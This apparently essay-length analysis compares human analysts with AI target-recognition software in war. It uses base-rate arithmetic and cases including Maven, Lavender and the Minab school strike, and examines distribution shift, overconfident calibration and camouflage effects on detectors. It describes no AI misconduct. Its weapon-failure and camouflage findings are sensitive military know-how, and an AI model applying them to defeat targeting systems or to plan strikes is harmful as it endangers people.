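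The two percentages can't serve as a benchmark because nobody has published the false-alarm rates, how many images the test contained, how long the analysts had for each, or whether they and the software saw the same ones. Maven's 60% may simply reflect a strict threshold for flagging targets. It also measures only the recognition models. CSIS notes that Maven Smart System draws on many other data feeds, so an operator using the whole platform might do better than 60% or be misled by the other feeds.

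Software that recognises targets less well than analysts could still find more of them when time is short. If analysts could look at only a tenth of the images that arrive, at 84% they would find 8.4% of all the targets, while software that went through every image at 60% would find 60% of them. A commander short of analysts would therefore have good reason to use the software for searching. The analyst's check on whatever it flags would still be worth keeping, because checking takes far less time than searching, as the novices in Missouri found.

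The figures are also old for this field. Probasco describes a 90-day cycle in which developers revised the software and soldiers tried it again, so the version that scored 60% is probably long out of use. The comparison shows that people once did much better than the software on some test, but it is poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the Pentagon's mapping and imagery agency, took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023. Its account is more favourable. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists objectives that Maven has "successfully aided", including improving the accuracy of its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". It is unclear from this wording whether the models have reached that level. The agency gives no scores, describes no test and does not identify the people whose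 performance the models are supposed to match.

Both statements could be true. Computer vision has improved quickly, and a model could have gone from 60% to well above 84% since the Army's tests. NGA may also have chosen an easier task, or compared its models with people working under time pressure. Without data, an outsider cannot tell which of these happened. The Army's figures carry some weight because they showed the machine behind, and a military customer has little reason to understate its own system's performance. NGA, however, had strong reason to present Maven well.

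### Language-and-vision models in 2026

A recent comparison with full details concerns civilian traffic. For *Front-to-Back*, Mots'oehli and Babeli (2026) drove through South Africa with one camera facing forward and one facing back, then tested whether people and general-purpose AI models could recognise the same car in both views. Each of the 500 test cases shows a vehicle from the front and asks which of at least three candidates in a later rear view is the same one. Drone analysts need a related skill when they follow a car that passes out of sight.

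Twenty-five adults judged 40 cases each within 25 minutes. They were right 94.0% of the time when they saw the whole front scene and 92.2% when they saw only the target vehicle cut out of it. The best of seven models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 76.6% on the cut-out vehicle and 62.8% on the whole scene. Random guessing would have scored about 18%. Seeing the scene around the vehicle helped people slightly, if at all, but lowered the accuracy of every model that gave meaningful answers.

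Mots'oehli and Babeli ran the models in June and July 2026 without training them for the task, whereas a military developer would train its software on thousands of examples, so the result doesn't estimate how Maven compares with an analyst. It does show that people were still better than general-purpose models at a visual matching task in the summer of 2026. Unlike the Army's comparison, the study has a published number of cases, a known time limit, and the same material for people and models.

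### When people get it wrong in war

Tests in a quiet room overstate how well people perform in combat, and the strongest evidence that machines do better comes from combat. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code, but crew members reported that it was descending and transmitting a military code. American investigators compared the recordings with the crew's accounts and concluded that stress and expectation had probably distorted how the crew read the data.

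In this case people misidentified the aircraft although the machine's data were correct, which is why Arkin and Heller both use it. But the combat system measured the airliner's height and received its code, and people did the identifying. A program that identified aircraft automatically would have had to weigh those readings against other evidence. The airliner had taken off from an airfield that Iran's military also used, and it did not answer the ship's warnings. A well-designed program might have given the climb and the civilian code enough weight to hold fire, but nobody can know how a program of 1988 would have weighed them.

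The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 went wrong in a different way. American forces expected a second attack after a suicide bombing at the airport killed 13 of their personnel and many more Afghans. Drone crews followed a white Toyota for about eight hours and concluded that the containers its driver was loading held explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers probably held water. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The Pentagon defended the strike at first but called it a mistake less than three weeks later. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for existing beliefs, and found no violation of the law.

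Better recognition software would not have corrected the main error, because the crews recognised that they were seeing a car and containers but were wrong about what these meant. But the inspector general also reported that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch. The crews missed the child, and software that flags people in a video might have detected them. The case therefore supports using software alongside human observers, which a rule requiring human control would allow.

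Two bodies of research suggest that such errors are common. Azmat Khan's 2021 investigation for *The New York Times* drew on more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties and on visits to the sites of American air strikes. She found that crews and analysts repeatedly mistook civilians for fighters. Larry Lewis, who analysed civilian casualties in Afghanistan for the American military, also found that misidentification was a major cause, and has argued that AI could help reduce it. Both studied real strikes, so their evidence includes the effects of fear, haste and poor intelligence, which are missing from laboratory tests.

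### Why a combat rate is not a human score

The share of civilian deaths that investigators trace to misidentification can't be compared with a machine's error rate in a test, because the two numbers have different denominators. Suppose an air force carries out 1,000 strikes, of which 40 kill civilians, and in 20 of those 40 the crew mistook a civilian for a fighter. Misidentification then explains half of the harmful strikes, although crews misidentified the target in only 2% of all strikes. Compared with a machine that has a 5% error rate in the laboratory, the 50% figure makes people look ten times worse and the 2% figure makes them look better, but neither comparison is valid.

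Even the 2% is an error rate only among things that crews decided to hit. A false-alarm rate requires the number of all the harmless people and vehicles they looked at, including those they left alone. If the crews in this example had struck 20 of 10,000 harmless people and vehicles they watched, their false-alarm rate would be 0.2%. If they had struck 20 of 100,000, it would be 0.02%. Armies do not routinely count the harmless people whom analysts watched and correctly ignored. Strike records also don't show how many real targets crews missed, so they can't provide a sensitivity to compare with the Army's 84%.

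The way researchers choose cases also makes it harder to judge how well people identify targets. A file of strikes that harmed civilians contains only failures, and they are human failures because people identified the targets. A file of harmful strikes by autonomous weapons would likewise contain only machine failures. The records are also incomplete, so people probably made more errors than the files show.

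Combat errors also have several causes. A crew may misidentify a target because of a false tip or a blurred picture. Heller's evidence that stress impairs judgement suggests that people will do worse in battle than in a test, but software also gets worse outside the laboratory, for different reasons. Comparing a soldier's battlefield record with a machine's benchmark score therefore counts the effect of war only on the soldier.

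A better comparison would use recorded video from past operations, including the many cases in which crews held fire. The software would receive the same video and tips that the crew had at the time. If investigators could establish what each person or vehicle was, researchers could see whether the crew and the software made errors on the same cases. If they made errors on different cases, a crew and software that checked each other could make fewer errors than either alone.

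## From recognising an object to naming a lawful target

A crew or a program could do well on recorded video and still be wrong about most of the vehicles it flagged on a real road. The University of Missouri's network did well in the laboratory but left about 2,000 false candidates in south-eastern China because real targets were so rare there.

### Precision and the base rate

Suppose a drone passes over 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. Its software has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. It flags 95 of the military vehicles and 198 of the 9,900 civilian ones. Only 95 of the 293 flags are right, which is a precision of 32%.

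The same steps give a general formula. If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, then

precision = (*s* × *b*) ÷ (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The top of the fraction is the share of all vehicles that the software flags correctly, and the bottom is the share that it flags at all. In the example, the top is 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.0095. The bottom adds the false alarms, 0.02 × 0.99, or 0.0198, for a total of 0.0293. About 32% of the flagged vehicles are therefore flagged correctly.

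The next table keeps the software the same and changes only the number of military vehicles among the 10,000. The counts are averages.

| Military vehicles | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% | 96.5% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% | 97.7% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% | 98.0% |

Almost every flag is right when half the vehicles are military, but about 21 in 22 are wrong when only one vehicle in a thousand is. The accuracy figure doesn't reveal this, since it rises slightly from the top of the table to the bottom. A developer who tests on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles can honestly publish the figures in the first row, and an army can then use the software in the conditions of the third.

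Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase precision in the third row only from 32% to 34%. To reach 90% precision, the software would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%, wrongly flagging 11 civilian vehicles instead of 198.

An army can also raise the base rate by choosing where to look. On a stretch of front line that civilians have left, most vehicles may be military, and the same software would perform as it does in the top rows. The arithmetic therefore supports the limits on time and area that Kayser and Pletsch want on legal grounds.

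A second check also helps if it is independent of the first. Suppose an analyst reviews the 293 flags, accepts 90% of the real targets and wrongly accepts 5% of the civilian vehicles. About 86 real targets and 10 civilian vehicles remain, so precision rises to about 90%, but the analyst has rejected about ten real targets. This assumes the analyst's mistakes are independent of the software's, which is unlikely if both look at the same blurred picture.

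The same arithmetic applies to people. A soldier with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, looking at the same 10,000 vehicles, would also be wrong about two flags in three. Low precision is therefore a reason to prefer people only if their error rates are lower. But software usually examines more vehicles than a person does. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees 50 vehicles a day would wrongly suspect one of them, while software that scans 10,000 would wrongly flag about 200. Whether anyone dies as a result depends on what the army does after a flag.

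### What a correct label leaves open

Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A tank qualifies by its nature, so identifying it correctly mostly settles whether it is a military objective. A house or bridge usually qualifies only because of its location or how soldiers use it, and its status can change while it looks the same. The example so far has left this out by treating "military" as a property that a good enough sensor could detect.

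The status of people changes faster. An army may attack enemy soldiers, but not those who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A soldier lying behind a rifle may be taking aim or unconscious. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A man carrying a crate towards a mortar may be bringing shells or food.

Heller replies that soldiers wear uniforms and raise their hands to surrender. This applies to a good part of a war between regular armies, but to much less of a war against fighters who dress like civilians.

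Around 2019, Joshua Hughes, a doctoral researcher in law at Lancaster University, examined ATR built on deep learning, which uses large neural networks. He concluded that it could comply with the rules on targeting only in very narrow circumstances, because such software cannot understand context and may seem to work as intended when it does not. Today's models are far more capable and can process an intelligence report alongside a photograph, so the claim that they can't use context at all is out of date. Much of his objection still holds, though, because no model can reliably recover a fact that is missing from everything it receives.

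The protocol also requires attackers who are in doubt to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house or school is not in military use. It doesn't specify how much doubt triggers these rules. But at 32% precision a flagged vehicle is more likely to be civilian than military, so it is hard to see how an attack based on the flag alone could be lawful.

### Lavender's 90%

In Gaza, where the Israeli army has been fighting Hamas since October 2023, fighters often can't be identified by their clothes. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, describes software of that name that the army used to infer who the fighters were. By the officers' account, the software analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's inhabitants and rated how likely each person was to belong to the military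 wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It did not recognise people in pictures. At its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, including low-ranking ones.

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army, which had used the lists only as an auxiliary tool, then gave sweeping approval to adopt them.

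Because the staff drew their sample from people the software had already selected, the 90% is a precision. It is more informative than a benchmark score because it already reflects how rare militants are in the population, but it does not measure how many militants Lavender missed. If the figure held for all 37,000, the software wrongly marked about 3,700 people by the army's own standard. Some 2.3 million people lived in Gaza, so the false-alarm rate would be under 0.2%, which is a tenth of the rate in the vehicle example and would look very good on a benchmark.

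The sample was also small for the use the army made of it. If it had 300 people, the margin of sampling error would be about three and a half percentage points either way, so the number of people wrongly marked could be between roughly 2,500 and 5,000. The estimate would apply only to the threshold in use when the staff drew the sample. If the army later lowered the threshold to get more names, precision would probably have fallen.

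The larger problem is that the staff counted an identification as correct if the person was affiliated with Hamas. Not everyone affiliated with Hamas was a fighter, because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil servants. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that members of an armed group lose their civilian protection only if their continuing role is to fight. Some states, including the United States, take a broader view of membership. If, for example, four in five of the affiliated people had a continuing fighting role, only 72% of those on the list would have been lawful targets on the Red Cross's reading, but the check would still have given a figure of 90%.

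It is also unclear how independent the check was of the software. If the staff consulted the same phone and surveillance records that Lavender's ratings were based on, they would tend to confirm even wrong ratings.

According to Abraham, officers then typically spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. That check could catch a woman the software had marked by mistake, but it could not distinguish a fighter from a male clerk. It would have raised precision very little, because most of the people wrongly marked were presumably men.

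The army disputes this account. It told the *Guardian*, with which +972 had shared its material, that it does not use AI to identify terrorists and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. A column in *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2024) reports the army's position that the computer's output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions. The two accounts differ less than they seem to over who decides, since an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has formally made the decision, but they conflict over how carefully officers examined each name.

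RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a London defence think tank, finds that the evidence suggests speed more than accuracy, but says that outsiders cannot fully test the reported claims without access to the systems. The 90% figure therefore rests on anonymous officers' accounts of an internal check that the army has not published. Nobody has reported how often Israeli analysts chose the wrong person when they compiled such lists by hand, so even if the 90% figure is right, it cannot show whether the software did better or worse than they did.

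### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children. Iranian state media gave higher figures.

In September, the mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and failed to "do everything feasible to verify that it was a military objective" (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The United States has not ratified the protocol that contains this duty, but the Red Cross regards the duty as customary law, which binds all states.

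Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded the school was the intended point of impact, and was not hit by a stray missile or damaged by an attack next door. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report. The administration has not directly accepted responsibility, although the head of US Central Command told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and President Trump said in June that "mistakes are made".

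If the mission is right, the missiles hit the intended building, but the planners were wrong about what it was. The school shares a block with buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which Just Security, an American law journal, describes as a lawful target. The school was once inside the Guard's compound. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which shows that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

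Press accounts of the American inquiry agree that the military was working from old information. In March the *New York Times* reported a preliminary finding that the United States was at fault and may have used outdated targeting data. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that the analyst's note went unseen because the military's systems did not share information. Three sources told CNN that staff, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the software for developing targets contained alerts to do so. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* repeats CNN's account. All of this comes from unnamed people, and the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October.

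It is officially unknown whether AI played any part, and reporters' sources have given different accounts. In March, former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that the analysts who had built the target list over the years were at fault. They said the compound was a fixed site that the military had probably listed long before, while the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets.

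EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a later Bloomberg investigation that drew on people involved in the internal review. Military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven Smart System then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. The software did not order or carry out the attack, but some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

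The later account deserves more weight on Maven's role because its sources had taken part in the review. The two accounts are also more compatible than their headlines. People left a false entry in a database, and software may have passed it on as a recommendation. Neither account describes a program mistaking a school for a barracks in an image, so better object recognition alone would not have prevented the strike.

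### Whether people would have done better

Defenders of machine targeting can cite Minab as evidence. People compiled the target list, missed the wall and the website, and, according to CNN, overrode the alerts. Albergotti argues that a closer look at the satellite images or a simple internet search could have prevented the error, and that AI would have been unlikely to make it because it can take in far more information than the human-led process. Sensors could also have revealed the missing fact, since new walls and a separate entrance were visible to anyone who compared recent images with old ones.

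This is a good argument for using software to check a target list. Central Command seems to accept it, since The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that the command has tightened its procedures since the strike and now uses more AI to verify intelligence. It is a weaker argument for letting machines choose targets alone, because nobody has published a test of whether the software available in February would have caught the error, and the software the army used apparently repeated it. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, which would have left reviewers less time to find errors. A list of 1,000 sites that was 99% right would still contain ten wrong ones.

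The case is also awkward for supporters of human control. Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision, and the retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision. If so, the strike might have satisfied a rule that required only a person's approval. That person could have saved the school only by checking something other than the old record, such as a recent photograph or the school's website.

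## Why accuracy falls in new places, weather and viewing angles

Recognition software keeps its sensitivity and false-alarm rate only while the images it receives resemble the ones its developers tested it on. Engineers call a mismatch distribution shift. A new country, a new season, a different camera or a higher-flying drone can cause it. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes it as one reason models get worse after deployment, and cites recent benchmarks on which even foundation models built for a particular field handled it unevenly.

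One cause is that networks can learn shortcuts, such as passing the MSTAR test by using the grass around a vehicle. A shortcut helps only while new images follow the same pattern as the training images. If the tanks in training mostly stood on sand and the lorries on asphalt, the network may label a tank on asphalt as a lorry.

### A change of scene

Shaya measured the effect on ATRNet-STAR, the Chinese radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types. The network learned from images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil. Shaya then tested it on other images from those two scenes, and on images from a city, a factory and a wood. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 2.5%.

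| Input | Same scenes as in training | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 75.6 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle only | 94.7 | 30.8 |

From the ground alone, the network identified three vehicles in four in the familiar scenes and almost none in the new ones. Hiding the ground raised the score in the new scenes by eight points, so the ground had been causing errors there. But reliance on the ground explains only a small part of the loss, because the score with only the vehicle visible also fell by 64 points between familiar and new scenes. Some of that drop may come from the strip of ground left inside the square. Much of it probably comes from the vehicles themselves, because their radar images change with their surroundings. Liu and colleagues show, for example, echoes from taller objects overlapping a vehicle's own.

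In their own tests of ten methods, Liu and colleagues measured accuracies of 12.9% to 33.6% on the new scenes. SARATR-X did best on the standard split, with 96.4%, but scored 19.5% on the new scenes. HDANet, which learns to outline and name the vehicle, did best on the new scenes but scored only 89.1% on the standard split. A buyer who chose by the standard score would have picked a poor system for new places. But rankings on new scenes can differ between studies. ConvNeXt beat SARATR-X in Shaya's tests and lost to it in those of Liu and colleagues, which Shaya attributes to differences in training.

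This test is harsh because the network had only two scenes to learn from, and some of the 40 types are small cars that differ mainly in make. Telling a tank from a bus is easier, and a military developer would train the software on more scenes, so the 22.8% doesn't predict how well a fielded system would perform. The result is more useful for showing that a developer who had only the 96.8% figure could not have foreseen the drop.

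### New viewing angles and gaps in the library

The standard MSTAR test changes the radar's angle by two degrees. Shaya tried much larger changes, training networks at some of ATRNet-STAR's four depression angles and testing them at the others. Every network had 230 training images per vehicle type, so training at more angles did not add data. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83% to 89% on new images from that angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away.

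Results varied widely around these averages, from 37% to 73% at a gap of 15 degrees. Models trained at other angles did worst on the steepest view. Spreading the same number of training images over two or three angles didn't help on average. It might help with much more data, but Shaya did not test that.

Some changes reduce accuracy much less than others. When Liu and colleagues trained SARATR-X in one radar band and tested it in another, it still scored 89.2%. When the training images showed vehicles from only a sixth of the compass directions, the best method scored 29.0% on the remaining directions. Switching to a different sensor can therefore reduce accuracy slightly or severely, depending on whether the new sensor also views targets from new directions.

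Armies rarely have equally good pictures of everything. Their reference library may show their own tanks from every side but a new enemy vehicle from only a few angles. To imitate this, Shaya first trained a network on images of all 40 types at 15 degrees, with none at 60, and tested it at 60. Accuracy was 22.4%. Shaya then added training images at 60 degrees for 30 of the types. Accuracy was 68.6% on those types but fell to 9.0% on the other ten.

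The network labeled 89.5% of the images of missing types as one of the 30 types it was trained on at that angle. Shaya attributes this to the steep view itself becoming a cue, because every training image that looked like 60 degrees showed one of those 30 types. The effect was small (71.0% to 68.6%) when the angles differed by only 15 degrees.

An operator who saw the system work well at the new angle would have no obvious reason to doubt it when it gave an unknown vehicle the name of a known one. Shaya calls these errors confident misidentifications, although the experiment counted the names and did not measure the confidence. The proposed remedy uses the radar's angle, which is always known. Software can calculate how far an image's angle is from that of the nearest reference picture of each candidate, and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This works for angles, but no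 instrument measures how far a village differs from the villages in the training data.

### Weather and poor footage

ATRNet-STAR can't show how weather affects accuracy, because the team recorded most of it on dry nights with little wind. Radar works through cloud, but most small drones carry cameras, and CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that fog, rain, snow and darkness can make ordinary and infrared cameras much less effective. Infrared cameras don't need daylight, but *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) finds large differences within and between infrared datasets, caused by place, time of day, altitude and weather. Test data for bad conditions are scarce. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a paper on cameras that spot drones, explains that existing datasets often have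 few images of bad weather or different seasons because such images are expensive to collect and label.

In a small test from the Dutch research institute TNO, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Benchmarks*) cut 289 pictures of vehicles out of three public videos of the war in Ukraine and labelled them by function, such as truck or self-propelled artillery. An off-the-shelf model that matches pictures to words, with no special training for the task, was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third.

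The researchers link the spread in accuracy to the quality of the footage. The second video was poor, and accuracy was 44% on a group of 57 pictures that came almost entirely from it. Snow seems to have mattered less, since accuracy ranged from 79% to 100% in the groups whose automatic descriptions mentioned it.

This suggests bad weather causes two different problems. Snow changes how a scene looks, which developers can address by adding snowy pictures to the training data. Blur removes detail that no training can restore, and human analysts lose it too. TNO gave no human score for the second video, so the 45% doesn't show that people would have done better.

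The test is also very small. Frames from one video look alike, so the 289 pictures are closer to three independent trials than to 289. Every picture contained a vehicle, so the test could not measure false alarms. The model's training data may have included these public videos, which would inflate its scores. Alblas and colleagues wanted to try out a tool that sorts a model's mistakes into groups, not to rate a weapon.

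They tried the same tool on photographs of dogs, where a different model named the breed correctly 90% of the time. When they added artificial rain, snow, motion blur or black bars to the photographs, it was right 38% of the time. But it was right on 94% of a group of photographs taken in real snow. Simulated weather can be much harsher than real weather, so a developer who relies on it may learn little about how a model will perform in a particular winter.

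### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile from an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its level of confidence implied that it was right 90% of the time. He found the overconfidence more worrying than the low accuracy, and blamed the training data.

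*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, from the news site Defense One, describes the missiles as surface-to-surface, while HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* describes them as surface-to-air. More important, the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show how much of the fall in accuracy came from the angle. Neither article says how many images the test used. This is a five-year-old anecdote about an experimental program and reveals little about the accuracy of current models.

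The gap between 25% and 90% is a failure of calibration. A program is well calibrated if its confidence matches its record, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Suppose two programs each name 100 vehicles and get 26 right. The first gives 90% confidence to 20 answers, of which 18 are right, and 10% confidence to the other 80, of which 8 are right. The second gives 90% confidence to everything. Although the programs are equally accurate, an army that acts only on answers with at least 80% confidence makes 2 mistakes with the first and 74 with the second.

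The first program is still useful because an analyst can take over the 80 doubtful cases, but no confidence threshold separates the second program's good answers from its bad ones. Calibration alone does not ensure that separation, since a program that gave every answer 26% confidence would be perfectly calibrated and still unable to sort them. Separating good answers from bad also matters for human control, because people check a proposal more carefully when something marks it as doubtful. In the Scud experiment, the software's cues raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

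Good calibration in the laboratory may not carry over to a new place. According to *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), Ovadia and colleagues found that several popular ways of estimating a model's uncertainty became significantly less well calibrated when the data differed from the training data. However, *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) checked calibration separately on cloudy and clear parts of satellite images, and found that its own method's confidence stayed close to its accuracy under cloud, a condition its developers had expected. For radar, Zhou and colleagues in 2025 still listed a system that warns about unfamiliar targets instead of forcing an answer as a task for future research.

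### Retraining on footage from the war

Supporters of machine targeting can reasonably reply that the software can be retrained on images from the place where the army will use it. This method works in civilian research. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) adapted vehicle detectors to new regions using an image-generating model and only rough labels for the new region. Their detectors scored 4% to 23% higher than ones trained only on the original region, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms.

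Maven's accuracy also fell in new places. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about the project, told The Wire China in 2026 that its algorithms, trained on desert footage, dropped to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The software missed tanks, could not tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, and failed in snow. The Americans then gathered satellite images, including some of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had the algorithms retrained. Manson said scores "started to come back up", "but that took time", and gave no final figure.

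She also said that Maven's team had no baseline for human performance, which makes the collapse hard to interpret, since American analysts might have struggled with the same snowy pictures. More data has not always solved the problem. The Pentagon began a big effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese ships, and its software can now recognise a Chinese destroyer, but accuracy at sea is still lower than anyone wants. A drop of spray on a boat's only camera can interrupt tracking.

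Ukraine has gone furthest in turning combat footage into training data. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in August 2026, described a platform called Avengers Labs with 5 million labelled frames, to which the ministry keeps adding. Software trained on these frames handles more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and, the ministry says, detects 70% of enemy targets. Britain gained access the same month, according to Antoniuk's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026), and Germany had made a similar agreement in April.

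The ministry has not published a false-alarm rate to go with the 70%, or a score from before the software learned from combat footage. DefenseMirror's *Ukrainian MoD, Palantir Tech Developing Drone Detection Models Using Russian War Data* reports the ministry's statement that real data significantly improve accuracy. That is probably true, given what happened to Maven, but the size of the gain is unknown outside the ministry.

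How fast retraining closes a gap depends on the task. CSIS reports that the makers of Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by sound, need about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type, and then update every station remotely. Images seem to be harder. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, developers said that the footage varies greatly in quality and that good labels are the expensive part. One said that tracking by thermal camera at night and by ordinary camera in daylight need separate training and evaluation. In November 2025, The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones* reported that developers still cautioned that the software reacts differently as weather and visibility change.

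Training footage is also most useful in the place where it was filmed. Antoniuk reports that the first product of the British agreement should protect a defence site in Britain from protesters and spies, which is another new setting for software trained on footage of trenches and tanks in Ukraine.

### Why each update needs a new test

Retraining alters the whole network, so it can make recognition worse for things that the new images do not contain. Shaya's partly filled library gives a rough idea of how much worse. Suppose an army's software has the 22.4% accuracy of Shaya's network trained with no images at 60 degrees, and an update adds such images for 30 of the 40 types. If the updated software matches Shaya's results for the partly filled library, its accuracy is 68.6% on those 30 types and 9.0% on the other ten. Overall accuracy rises to about 54% if all types are equally common, but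 accuracy on the ten types falls by more than half. A developer who published only the overall score would report a large improvement and leave out this loss. The parallel is loose, because Shaya trained separate networks and did not update one.

Training on new conditions can also reduce accuracy in old ones. In Shaya's angle experiments, networks that divided their 230 images per type among two or three angles scored 71% to 85% at those angles, compared with 83% to 89% for networks whose images all came from one angle. An army that replaces some of its summer training footage with winter footage may therefore lose some accuracy in summer. Retraining can also shift the confidence scores, so that the old threshold no longer gives the same false-alarm rate.

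The choice of test images matters as much as the repetition. When Alblas and colleagues sorted the Ukraine pictures by surroundings, the groups largely matched the three videos. If frames from one video appear in both the training and test sets, the score has the same flaw as one from ATRNet-STAR's random split. A fair test needs whole flights left out of training, preferably ones flown later.

Heller proposes that people certify a weapon before the fighting and then leave it to work, but a certificate could cover only one version of the software, in conditions like those of its test. An army that retrains its software every few weeks, or moves from open steppe into a city, would have to measure the software's accuracy again. It would also have to measure its soldiers' accuracy again, because they too do worse in some terrain than in others.

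## Camouflage, decoys and deliberate deception

Snow and steep camera angles lower a program's accuracy, but an army that knows how often it snows can test its software on snowy footage and estimate its accuracy over a winter. Deliberate deception is harder to allow for, because enemy soldiers notice which of their vehicles survive and copy whatever protected them.

Suppose a program misses 5% of tanks in the open and 60% of tanks under a certain kind of camouflage net. If one tank in ten had the net during testing, the measured miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60%, or 10.5%. Once the enemy learns that the net works and puts it on every tank, the same program misses 60% of them.

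In general, if conditions 1, 2, 3 and so on make up shares *p* of a test and produce error rates *e*, the test measures

average error = *p*₁*e*₁ + *p*₂*e*₂ + *p*₃*e*₃ + …

The climate determines how often targets appear in each kind of weather, but in a war the enemy determines how often they appear in many other conditions, such as under camouflage nets. It will make the condition with the highest error rate as common as it can, but not universal, because nets take time to put up and can get in a crew's way.

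The law of war permits most military deception. The First Additional Protocol lists camouflage and decoys among the ruses that armies may use, though it forbids soldiers to kill by pretending to be civilians. Concealment mainly causes missed targets, and imitation causes wasted strikes. Manipulating the software's input can make it give a wrong label or no label.

### Camouflaged vehicles

Researchers at the Dutch institute TNO measured how camouflage affects a detector. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 real photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles, 24 for each of 15 classes, and tested it on 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles from the web. Of these, 93 showed foliage, 141 netting and 69 multi-spectral covers, which armies use against infrared and radar sensors as well as the eye.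 The researchers could find camouflaged pictures for only seven of the classes, and multi-spectral ones for only four.

The score is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, average precision summarises the share of the software's detections that are correct as the confidence threshold falls and the software finds more of the vehicles. mAP averages this over the classes and, in this study, over ten levels of strictness about how closely the software's box must fit the vehicle. A perfect detector scores 100, but a score of 57 does not mean that the detector identifies 57% of vehicles correctly.

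| Training images | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars over some vehicles | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
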